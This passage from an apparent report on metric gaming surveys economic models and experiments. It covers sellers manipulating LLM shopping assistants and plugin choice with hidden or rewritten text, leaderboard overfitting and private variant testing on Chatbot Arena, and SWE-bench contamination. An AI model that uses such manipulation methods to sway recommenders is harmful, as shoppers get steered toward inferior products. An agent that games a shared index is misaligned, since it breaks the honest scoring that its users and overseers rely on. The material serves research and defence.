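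In the marketplace, being good at gaming would have the same effect as having low costs. An agent that can game with very little effort could rationally reject an agreement to stop, even while gaming was driving customers away, unless the others offered it more than an equal share of the benefits.

### How distrust sustains itself

Most markets have only partial traceability. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) studies such markets, where customers see an individual's record imperfectly and so also rely on what they know about the group. The group's reputation wouldn't matter if customers saw individual records perfectly, and no individual would have a reason to protect it if customers couldn't see those records at all.

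Tirole's model has three types of agent. Some are always honest, some always cheat, and opportunists weigh what they gain by cheating against the risk to their record. A customer may find out that an agent has cheated before. She then chooses whether to offer it a valuable task that cheating would badly damage or a safer, less valuable one. In the marketplace, she might let an agent pay her suppliers, or only let it draft payments for an employee to approve.

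In the simplest version, past cheating comes to light with the same probability x each period. Suppose that customers trust agents with clean records. An opportunist then stays honest if

G < xδ(B − b),

where G is the gain from cheating once, δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one, and B − b is how much more the agent earns from the valuable task. If x is 0.2, δ is 0.9 and B − b is 10, the right-hand side is 1.8, so a gain of 1 isn't worth the risk.

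Suppose that opportunists generally cheat. Many clean records then belong to uncaught cheats, and customers may offer everyone only the safer task. An honest agent then gets no reward for its clean record, so opportunists do better by cheating, which justifies the customers' distrust. For some parameter values, both the honest and the corrupt outcome can sustain themselves with the same agents and the same rewards.

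A temporary shock can permanently push such a market from the honest outcome to the corrupt one. In Tirole's example, cheating becomes so profitable for one period that every agent does it. Those agents now have spoiled records and keep cheating. Customers can't tell newcomers from established agents, so newcomers suffer for "the original sin of their elders" and, if turnover is slow enough, have no incentive to be honest. A one-period crackdown doesn't undo the damage. Tirole presents this asymmetry as an example and had no general proof.

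As Winfree and McCluskey note, Tirole doesn't consider the size of the group. But his result shows that size isn't the only factor, because a market with a given number of agents may be honest or corrupt depending on its past. An index might have trouble winning back customers after one bad year of gaming, and honest new agents would bear some of the harm.

### When competition overrides scruples

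All these models leave out the possibility that the people who run a company care enough about serving customers well to give up some profit, which could limit gaming. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) uses a simulation to study whether such scruples survive when agents compete on a proxy, a score that captures only part of the goal.

The simulation typically has 100 agents. Each has a talent, which makes effort easier, and a practice, a way of working that leans more towards the goal or the proxy. Agents know what their work does for the goal and get some satisfaction from it. They also want their proxy score to stay above a survival threshold, which only the top tenth pass when competition is fiercest. In each round, agents choose how much effort to make. Some of those below the threshold then drop out, and new agents take their place,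 copying the practices of winners with small random changes.

Practices drift towards the proxy at every level of competition. Agents whose work leans towards the goal find it harder to reach the threshold, and when competition is fierce, many get discouraged and make less effort, including some very talented ones. They are also more likely to drop out, and their replacements learn from agents who scored well. As a result, the population behaves less scrupulously without any individual having to abandon their scruples.

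Agents' concern for the goal limits the drift. Braganza contrasts his simulation with an earlier model by Smaldino and McElreath, in which agents had no such motive and practices worsened until they were as bad as possible. In his simulation, the drift stops earlier, at a point that depends mainly on how informative the proxy is about the goal and how strongly agents care about the goal. Stronger competition speeds up the drift but hardly changes where it stops. When Braganza let agents adjust their practices as well as their effort, they settled about twice as far from pure pursuit of the proxy.

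In Braganza's contest, varying the number of agents from 10 to 500 changed only how much the results differed between runs. This is compatible with Winfree and McCluskey's result because the two models reward agents differently. In Braganza's contest, a fixed fraction of agents lose in each round, regardless of how well the group serves the goal. The agents have no shared income that gaming could shrink, so it doesn't matter how many of them would have split the loss. The same would be true of a marketplace with captive customers.

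The simulation also suggests that someone who watches only the proxy will choose too much competition. Over the first 100 rounds, more competition stopped improving contributions to the goal once about 40% of agents lost each round, whereas proxy scores were highest at about 60%. Braganza reports that the agents' patterns of effort resemble those in laboratory contests, which gives some support to that part of the model. But he chose the strength of the agents' scruples instead of measuring it, so the simulation can't predict how far any real market would drift.

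A company in the marketplace could reproduce the selection step without meaning to. If it tests several versions of its agent, keeps the highest scorer on the index and builds the next versions from it, it will favour versions that game the index, even if nobody at the company has noticed the gaming or would approve of it.

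## Measured losses when many parties game one AI signal

When many agents game one metric, the agents may lose income, the metric may lose information, or both. An experiment shows the full dilemma only if each agent gains by gaming the metric but all of them lose when all do it. To show that the metric also lost information, the experimenters need to know how good each agent really is.

None of the experiments described here does all of this. One from 2024 shows the dilemma among sellers but doesn't measure information. Later ones measure what a lone seller can gain, or how much information a ranking signal loses when many writers chase it. The remaining evidence comes from a real labour market, where AI tools made a once costly signal almost free. (AI leaderboards, where the competitors are the models themselves, come in the next section.)

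### Four sellers and one shopping assistant

Some search services use a language model to read several web pages and recommend a product. Sellers write those pages, so they can add text that shoppers may never see to sway the model. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested this in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* on two such services, Bing and Perplexity, using web pages they made for fictitious products.

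In one test, Bing chose between two comparable cameras. When neither seller manipulated its page, Bing always recommended both cameras. When one seller did, Bing recommended that seller's camera 2.5 times as often as the rival's. Bing had already been recommending the seller's camera every time, so the seller's advantage came entirely from Bing recommending the rival's less often. In another test, a fictitious camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Manipulation raised its recommendation rate from 34% to 59%, about the same as the real cameras' rate.

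Nestaas and colleagues then had four listings compete and varied how many contained manipulation. A seller that had held back could improve its recommendation rate relative to its rivals by starting to manipulate, no matter how many others already did. But when all four listings contained manipulation, the assistants recommended the products less often than when none did.

All four sellers can lose at once only because the assistants could name several products or none. If an assistant always named exactly one product, the four recommendation rates would add up to 100% however many sellers cheated, and one seller could lose only if another gained. Claude 3 Opus, the Anthropic model that the researchers used through Perplexity, often recommended nothing when it read several manipulated pages, which left fewer recommendations for the sellers to share.

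The researchers found the same pattern with plugins, which are outside services that a language model can call on, such as a source of news or flight times. The model chooses a plugin by reading descriptions that the providers write, much as a customer's AI agent might choose from the marketplace. A provider could make the model up to 7.2 times as likely to pick its plugin as a comparable competitor's. When several providers tried this at once, they lost traffic overall.

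This is the full dilemma for recommendations. It is less certain that it is also one for income, because Nestaas and colleagues had no sales to count. A camera that an assistant recommends alone probably sells better than one it recommends beside a rival, but nobody measured by how much. The researchers also had to ask the assistants to search their test site by name, since its pages would not have ranked high enough in an ordinary search. The sellers didn't compete repeatedly, unlike those in the ranking model described later.

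The experiment can't show that the recommendations lost information, because the products were fictitious and had no real quality for a recommendation to track. Its exact rates are also out of date. The researchers told the affected companies about the problem in March 2024, Microsoft began building further protections, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

### What a lone seller can gain now

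Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means editing content so that AI systems show it more prominently. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 GEO methods under identical conditions. They took lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, and changed the description of one item at a time, covering 729 items in all. After each change, a language model ranked the list in ten shuffled orders. On their scale, an item that moves from last place to first gains 1, and one that doesn't move gains 0.

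The most effective method was an automated search that tested many additions to a description on the ranker and kept the best. It gained 0.18 on average, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten, and moved 24% of the items into first place. The six best ordinary rewrites, made without using the ranker, gained 0.08 to 0.13. Methods that used the ranker's internal weights to compute strings of text gained at most 0.03, probably because they had tuned the text to a request worded differently from the one the ranker received.

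These differences matter because, in Frankel and Kartik's model, a score loses information only when agents differ in gaming ability. Suppose three sellers have equally good products. One leaves its description alone and gains nothing. Another asks a chatbot for a general improvement and gains about one place. The third uses an automated search, which took 74 queries to the ranker per item on average, and gains nearly two. The three products now rank differently even though they are equally good.

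Nimase and colleagues also found that published gains depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Texts from one method gained 0.25 under its developers' own evaluation script but only 0.05 under the shared conditions. Their own figures also need some caution, because all four language models they used as rankers are small ones from 2024, and no method gained more than 0.10 on GPT-4o-mini, the hardest of them to influence.

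Filters removed some of the advantage. A language model judge caught about three quarters of the rewrites that added statistics or quotations, but only 31% of the general improvements. Its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions. After this filtering, the general improvements kept 0.108 of their 0.125 gain. A simple list of promotional words caught 74% of the general improvements, but only 19% of the rewrites that added statistics.

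A product's rise harms shoppers only if it overtakes better ones. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore studied products that a shopping assistant should not favour. They wrote 600 shopping requests in six categories, such as baby monitors and office chairs, each with firm requirements and softer preferences. A language model labelled how well each available product met them, and the researchers checked a sample of 60 cases by hand. They then chose products that were not the best match and, for each, rewrote one source that the seller would control. A rewrite might claim a feature the product lacked, leave out a drawback, or present the seller's own page as an independent buyer's guide.

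As a control, they wrote honest versions that kept the drawback in, using the same format and a similar length. The table compares these with the average of eight manipulations that resemble plausible marketing.

| Model giving the advice | Inferior product in the top three, honest text | The same, manipulated text | First choice breaks a firm requirement, honest text | The same, manipulated text |
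|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 80% | 17% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8% | 78% | 24% | 84% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 13% | 91% | 41% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 73% | 23% | 73% |

The largest increase from a single manipulation was 83 percentage points. The best defence made the model list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking the products. For Qwen3.6, this cut the inferior product's rate from 78% to 39%, still far above the 8% with honest text.

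The damage was mostly to the first suggestion. For the three smaller models, the chance that the top three included at least one of the best-matching products fell by at most about 3 percentage points. A shopper who compared all three suggestions would therefore lose much less than one who bought the first.

These effects aren't comparable with the gain of 1.6 places, though they look far larger. Wen and colleagues built each rewrite around the shortcoming that should have ruled the product out, and they chose products that the models rarely recommended without the rewrite. Nimase and colleagues used every item in their lists, including the 9% already in first place.

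Both experiments show that sellers have a strong incentive to game an otherwise honest ranking, and Wen and colleagues show that users can suffer when one seller does. But neither experiment let more than one seller manipulate at a time, so they don't show what would happen if all the sellers did. The manipulations might partly cancel, as equal inflation does, or the assistant might stop making recommendations, as Claude 3 Opus often did.

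### Twenty rounds of chasing the winners

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated what happens to information when many writers adapt to one ranking. They used six collections, covering retail products, video games, books, web pages, news and debates. Each collection had 20 queries, with five to ten competing documents per query.

In each of 20 rounds, a Google language model ranked the documents. A statistical procedure then picked the five features that best distinguished the top tenth of documents from the rest, out of 25 measurable features such as length, readability and citation density. An OpenAI model rewrote about 29% of the other documents, chosen at random, to bring them closer to the top tenth on those five features, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. At the start and after every fifth round, an Anthropic model scored each document for accuracy, completeness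 and usefulness.

The outcome relevant to information is quality–ranking alignment, Gao and colleagues' term for the rank correlation between a document's quality score and its closeness to the current winning profile. That profile is the winners' average on the five chosen features. When alignment is high, documents that resemble the winners also tend to be good. Over the 20 rounds, alignment fell in all six collections, by 0.068 on average, with falls ranging from 0.018 for books to 0.107 for web pages.

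These falls are small in absolute terms, but alignment was weak to begin with. It fell from 0.164 to 0.060 for news, from 0.110 to 0.063 for retail products and from 0.104 to 0.039 for debates, a loss of between about 40% and 65%. It was still positive in every collection at the end. The documents generally did not get worse (average quality barely changed in several collections and rose in retail), but, as in the marketplace with five agents, it became harder to tell good from bad.

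Repeatedly rewriting documents might weaken the relationship regardless of the aim. To check this, Gao and colleagues repeated the simulation in three collections, using the same rewriting procedure but randomly chosen targets.

| Collection | Change in alignment, chasing the winners | Change in alignment, random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

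Alignment fell further in all three collections when the writers chased the winners, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the result. Rewriting alone may explain about a third of the fall for news. The comparison for debates is weaker because alignment in the control started at only 0.009 and had little room to fall towards zero. The control also had only three runs per collection.

Alignment is also an imperfect measure of how informative the ranking is. It covers five features that the statistical procedure picks anew each round, while the ranker reads the whole text and may respond to aspects of quality that none of the 25 features captures. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that missing features could account for part of the decline. Their result supports the claim that copying the winners became a poorer guide to quality more strongly than the claim that the ranking itself did.

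The simulation may exaggerate the problem in some ways. The ranker stayed the same for all 20 rounds, whereas a real platform can retrain it or adopt rules that reward substance, which a later section covers. The simulated writers also had much clearer information about what wins than real writers would. But the simulation may also understate the problem, because each round drew a new random set of documents for rewriting, so no writer was persistently better at gaming than the others. A market in which some sellers optimise constantly and others never do might lose more information.

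The simulation leaves out the writers' side of the dilemma. It includes no sales and no cost of rewriting, and each query has only one first place, so the writers can't all fall in the ranking. It also picks at random which writers rewrite, so the results can't show whether a writer would choose to.

### Job applications that anyone can write

Freelancer.com is an online marketplace where people apply for short jobs by naming a price and writing a proposal. Tailoring a proposal to the job used to take some effort, so employers could learn something about the applicant from it. Language models then removed almost all of that effort. Someone who uses one to apply for a programming job looks more suitable without becoming a better programmer, which counts as gaming here even if the applicant doesn't mean to deceive anyone.

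Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs on the site from January 2021 to July 2024. They compared the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the period after it, mainly its last four months. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18 on how well it addressed the job. They measured effort by the time applicants took between opening a job post and applying, which the site recorded. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half.

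Even that little effort was informative. The same worker wrote more tailored proposals when she spent more time on them. Among hired workers, each extra point on the tailoring scale was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of completing the job with a five-star rating. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26.

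In the later period, that figure dropped to $15, and tailoring no longer predicted five-star work. Proposals from the site's own AI writing tool, introduced in April 2023, scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those that took more time scored lower. Yet the time applicants spent still predicted how well they did the job, almost as strongly as before. Workers still differed in ways that mattered to employers, but employers could no longer see those differences in the proposals.

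The proposals' scores became more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 3.0 to 4.6. This resembles the pattern in *Muddled Information*, where differences in gaming account for more of the variation in scores. Much of the added variation presumably came from who used AI tools and how, but the researchers could observe only the use of the site's own tool.

ChatGPT may also have changed which tasks employers post and how productive workers are, so comparing hiring before and after its release can't isolate the effect of the lost signal. Galdin and Silbert therefore estimated a model of the market before ChatGPT, in which more able workers find it easier to write a tailored proposal. They then simulated the same market without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

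In the simulation, average wages fell by 5% and the workers' total surplus, which is what they earn beyond their costs, fell by 4%. The employers came out very slightly ahead, even though they had relied on the signal, because they hired less able people but paid them less. Abler workers in this market tended to have higher costs, so they lost jobs to cheaper, less able applicants once everyone had to compete mainly on price. In the linear model, by contrast, the users bear the loss of information while the agents' total reputation stays the same.

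*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) provides a check on these estimates, using data from the same site. The researchers followed 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months in 2023, before and after the site introduced its writing tool. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. Access raised the chance that an employer got in touch by about 5%, but this estimate was not robust, so it is only suggestive evidence that each worker gained from the tool.

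The evidence of damage to the signal is much stronger. The correlation between tailoring and being contacted fell by 52%, beginning in the first month. It fell for letters that workers wrote with the tool and for those they wrote without it. Employers couldn't tell the two apart, so people who still tailored their own letters got less credit for it, just as agent D's honest 83 lost its meaning in the marketplace index.

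But Cui and colleagues found no evidence that overall hiring, wages or job completion changed. They consider this result preliminary and say it may not hold in the long term. The finding doesn't refute the simulation, which removes all the information from proposals, whereas the tool weakened a signal that ChatGPT had probably already begun to erode. The 19%, the 14% and the workers' loss of surplus are all estimates from a model. Observations support the loss of information in this market, but not yet a dilemma in which workers as a group end up worse off.

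Employers could also go by a worker's reputation score on the site, and the correlation between that score and being contacted rose by 22% as tailoring lost its value. This may not have helped them much in finding able workers, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that the characteristics employers can see, including reputation, account for only about 3% of the differences in ability. The shift probably hurt capable newcomers, who have no reputation yet and can no longer make up for that with a careful proposal.

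## How repeated use wears out a shared test

A test can lose information even when nobody is trying to game it. Suppose the marketplace operator scores agents on a fixed set of 1,000 practice invoices. A company trying to improve its agent submits it, looks at the score, changes the agent and submits it again. Some changes raise the score because they help with invoices in general, and others because they happen to suit those 1,000. The company can't tell the two apart, so it keeps both. After enough rounds, the score is a poorer guide to how the agent will handle a customer's invoices.

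### Why feedback breaks the guarantee

Machine learning developers usually train a model on one set of examples and test it on another, called a held-out test set or holdout. If the test items are a random sample of the cases that matter, the score is a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on all those cases, and a bigger test gives a closer estimate.

One holdout can serve a huge number of models, provided that developers fix them all before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound. With n test items and k models, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most

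2k × exp(−2ε²n).

For 10,000 items and an error of 3 percentage points, this chance stays below 5% for up to about 1.6 million models.

The bound assumes that each model is independent of the test items. The first model meets this condition, but a developer who builds the second after seeing the first one's score has learned something about those items. Statisticians call choices that depend on earlier scores adaptive.

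Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how much a developer can learn from scores alone. The attacker submits many sheets of random yes-or-no guesses to a test with hidden answers. Each sheet gets about half the answers right, but some do slightly better by luck. The attacker keeps those sheets and, for each item, submits the answer that most of them gave. This majority vote is right noticeably more often than the individual sheets because it combines their small advantages. By a rough calculation, a vote built from 1,000 random sheets would score about 61% on a 4,000-item test, while still getting only half of any new items right.

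Honest developers keep the changes that raised their score and combine them, which can have the same effect as submitting random guesses and combining the ones that scored well.

### A budget of queries

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, worked out how many adaptive queries a test can answer to a given accuracy. A query is any request for an average over the test items, such as a model's score. The table leaves out some slower-growing factors.

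| How developers use the test | How the number of accurate answers grows with the number of items, n | Effect of doubling the test |
|---|---|---|
| They fix all models in advance and see exact scores | Exponentially | Roughly squares the number |
| They adapt to exact scores | In proportion to n | Doubles it |
| They adapt to scores with added noise | Nearly in proportion to n² | Roughly quadruples it |

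Adding noise keeps a test accurate by hiding the influence of any single item, so developers can learn how well a model does in general but find out little about particular items. The technique comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. Dwork and colleagues also found a way to answer exponentially many adaptive queries, but it takes far too much computing time. Other researchers have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can answer many more than n² such queries.

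A test can last longer if it reveals less when a developer's results on the training data and the holdout agree. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that compares the two results. If they are close, the developer learns only that they are close. With a holdout of n examples, the test can answer a number of queries exponential in n, as long as the results disagree no more than about n² times. Developers therefore reach that limit mainly by overfitting, which means fitting their model to quirks of particular data.

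Blum and Hardt's method for public leaderboards, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a team can see only about 100 new scores, however often it submits. On a test with 4,000 items, increasing submissions from 10 to 1,000 lets an attacker cause about ten times as much error on an ordinary leaderboard, but raises the bound on the Ladder's error by only about 13%.

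The Ladder is weaker against a participant with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Separate companies could have a similar effect without breaking any rule if they publish their methods and scores and hire each other's staff, because they then pool much of what they have learned about the test.

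### Tests that survived heavy reuse

These limits describe the worst case, and real contests often do better. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a photo-quality prediction contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle used 3,600 items for the public leaderboard and another 8,400 for the final ranking. The teams had hardly overfitted, and the leading submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the final ones. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who check only whether a new version clearly beats their previous best ignore most of the information in their scores, which has an effect similar to using a Ladder.

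In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had been reusing for years. Models scored lower on the new images but kept nearly the same order, so the old tests could still distinguish better models from worse ones. The same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores across many Kaggle contests and found little overfitting. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* that overfitting did seem to occur with smaller datasets.

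Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014 that final scores on Kaggle frequently revealed significant overfitting. *OpenML*, a much later paper about a platform for sharing datasets, says the platform's team knew of no documented case of overfitting caused by reusing a dataset. Researchers may disagree partly about what counts as a problem, since reuse that inflates all scores by a similar amount doesn't change the ranking.

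### When many researchers share one dataset

Thompson and colleagues describe how open scientific datasets, a shared resource, decay through use. Researchers search these datasets for relationships between variables. By convention, they accept a finding if chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. A researcher who runs two tests on the same data should lower that threshold to 2.5% for each.

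Suppose the two tests give p-values of 0.1% and 4%. A researcher who runs both uses a stricter threshold and accepts only the first finding. But if two researchers run one test each, neither sees a reason to be stricter. The literature then gains two findings from the same data, even though both researchers followed current standards.

To see how much this matters, Thompson and colleagues took a well-known brain imaging dataset and compared 182 measures of behaviour with 68 measurements of the thickness of the brain's cortex, running 12,376 tests. They got two positive findings when they corrected for all the tests together, but 30 or 44, depending on the method, when they treated each behaviour as a separate study and corrected only within it. Nobody knows which relationships are real, but Thompson and colleagues consider the increase good evidence of false positives.

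Later researchers could correct for all the earlier tests, but they would then face stricter thresholds, so each use of the data would leave less for the next user, as in a fishery. In one scheme, all users share a total allowance of 5% for false positives, and each test uses up half of what is left. The first test has to meet a threshold of 2.5%, and the tenth about 0.005%. The tenth researcher might miss a real relationship only because nine other people had already tested something else.

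A less strict scheme divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests so far, so the tenth researcher uses 0.5%. But the risk of at least one false positive can rise to about 15% after ten tests. None of the schemes that Thompson and colleagues examined kept the data open, preserved the incentive to share them and held the false positive rate steady at the same time.

Researchers could also agree to use up the allowance more slowly. Thompson and colleagues warn that this wouldn't work if even one of them failed to comply. One careless researcher would indeed break a guaranteed ceiling on errors, but in a group of a hundred would probably add only a few false findings. A bigger practical obstacle is that researchers often don't publish tests that found nothing, so nobody knows how much of the allowance is left.

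### The best of many tries

A developer can gain from noise in a test without learning anything about its items. Suppose a company makes several equally good variants of a model, has them all scored and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the variants' true quality plus random error, so the company has picked the luckiest variant. Manheim and Garrabrant list such selection among their causes of Goodhart effects.

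If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of two is on average about 0.6 standard deviations too high. The best of ten is about 1.5 too high, the best of 27 about 2.0, and the best of 50 about 2.25. Most of the inflation comes from the first few tries.

When the variants do differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real. About half of the lead is real if the true differences have the same spread as the errors. Testing many variants is therefore a sensible way to find a good model, but the winner's score tends to overstate how good it is.

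If every company published the best of 27 variants, the ranking would lose little accuracy. It loses more if some companies test 27 variants and others test one, as it does when agents differ in their ability to game the metric.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a request, compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers acknowledge that most of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

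*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some providers tested many variants in private and published only the one they preferred. It counted 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. It also counted ten from Google and one from the startup Reka, but none from academic laboratories. The abstract of the conference version omits Meta's name but adds that the provider's one public model entered the leaderboard in second place.

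Singh and colleagues simulated how much this practice could raise a score. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, and another reports about 50 points for 20. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, because extra tries never lower the expected maximum. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain's size depended entirely on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

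An experiment on the live site helps reconcile these numbers. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the best of 50 identical copies would score about 24 points too high. That is roughly twice LMArena's figure but far below 100, and scores based on more votes are less noisy.

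LMArena replied that the copies' scores didn't really differ because their margins of error overlapped. This is true, but a provider that publishes its best score still benefits from chance differences, which in this case changed the ranking by several places.

The better argument from Arena's operators is that a released model keeps collecting votes. These new votes don't depend on how the provider chose the model, so they gradually correct a score that started high by luck. On a fixed test, the lucky score would stay. The distortion on Arena is therefore probably greatest just after a launch, when a high rank also brings the most publicity.

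LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Even with equal permission, big companies could still test many more variants because they develop more models.

A model can suit Arena's voters better than it suits other users, and collecting new votes doesn't fix this. Providers receive data from comparisons involving their models and can train on it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download received 29.7% between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%,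 with limited benefit on other tasks.

LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have been equally impressed. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena, but it might not hold for a model trained on this kind of data. The experiment is good evidence that training can raise one score much more than others, but weaker evidence of the size of the effect on Arena itself.

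Meta's entry is a real case of tailoring a model to the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model was customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard and tightened their rules.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena (now called Arena) to publish every private result and to limit private testing, for instance to three variants per provider at a time. The operators have apparently done neither. Providers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing, under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records no limit on variants between April and October 2026.

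The operators did change other rules. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had effectively disappeared from the comparisons, though the operators had officially listed only 47 as retired. Since June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the operators have kept a public list of the models they retire. They also label a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has received enough votes after its release. A provider that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

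The preliminary label indicates that a score may be partly due to luck, but it doesn't include the number of variants the provider tried, which readers would need to correct for that luck themselves.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

People can learn a test's contents slowly from its scores, but a language model can learn whole answers at once if they are in its training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects, with hidden tests that check whether a model's fix works. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's post *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision.

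The original fixes are in public code that many developers use to train models. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns on each problem. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's description. OpenAI also found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

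The benchmark also contained faulty problems. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that one of its older models often failed to solve, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. For example, some tests rejected working fixes that didn't use a particular function name, even though the description never mentioned it. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

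If all 82 problems were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, an honest model could score at most about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the leading models may have been close to that limit. This is called saturation, when a test no longer distinguishes the best models because they all score near the maximum.

Of these three problems, only exposure in training comes from using the benchmark, and even that isn't entirely due to the benchmark, since some of the fixes were on the public web before it existed. The faulty items were faulty from the start. Saturation comes from models getting better, and it would eventually happen even to a secret test with perfect items.

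The faults made exposure to the original fixes more valuable. When a test requires a function name that the description leaves out, a model that has seen the fix has a large advantage over a better programmer that hasn't. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one, the model mentioned a parameter that the problem didn't state and connected it with a later version of the software.

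Scores can also rise for more innocent reasons. When Epoch AI upgraded the software that models use to work on the problems and raised the limits on how much text they could process, the same models scored significantly higher.

Developers who want to protect a benchmark can remove its problems from their training data. This takes work, and their models will then probably score lower than equally good models from rivals who don't do it. Customers who see only the scores will prefer the rivals' models.

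## Restraint through repeated dealings and norms

A company that keeps a benchmark's problems out of its training data might accept losing some customers for a while if its restraint led its rivals to hold back too. Companies on the same index usually compete month after month, so each can respond to what the others did before. Under some conditions, this repeated competition makes restraint profitable without an enforcer.

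### Conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperators refrain from gaming a shared metric as long as the others do, and start gaming it once the others start. This gives even a selfish company a reason to refrain, because if it games the metric now, the others will game it later.

The strength of that reason depends on the discount factor δ. As in Tirole's model, δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one, and it reflects both impatience and the chance that the dealings end. If a company values next period's money at 99% of today's but has a 20% chance of leaving the market before then, its δ is about 0.79. A period is the time rivals need to notice gaming and respond, so slow detection also lowers δ.

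Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, prove a version of a standard result in game theory. If another round is likely enough, repeated play can sustain any outcome that everyone prefers to mutual defection. But mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so repeated play doesn't guarantee restraint.

They also tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four social dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 in single games. When the models played repeatedly with the same partners, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, the average was 0.59.

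Changing that chance to 70% or 90% made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest of the four games. This doesn't contradict the theory, which puts the threshold for cooperation at 50% with these payoffs. Every chance tested was above that threshold, so defection was never the only rational choice.

### Hu's model of ranking manipulation

*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) applies this reasoning to sellers who manipulate an AI system's recommendations. Two sellers of equally good products share a market worth 1 per period. Manipulation costs c and works with probability p. If it works for only one seller, that seller gets the whole market. If it works for both, they share a smaller market, worth k, because users trust the recommendations less. If it works for neither, they split the full market evenly. A seller's expected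 payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Seller holds back | 1/2 | (1 − p)/2 |
| Seller manipulates | 1/2 + p/2 − c | 1/2 − (1 − k)p²/2 − c |

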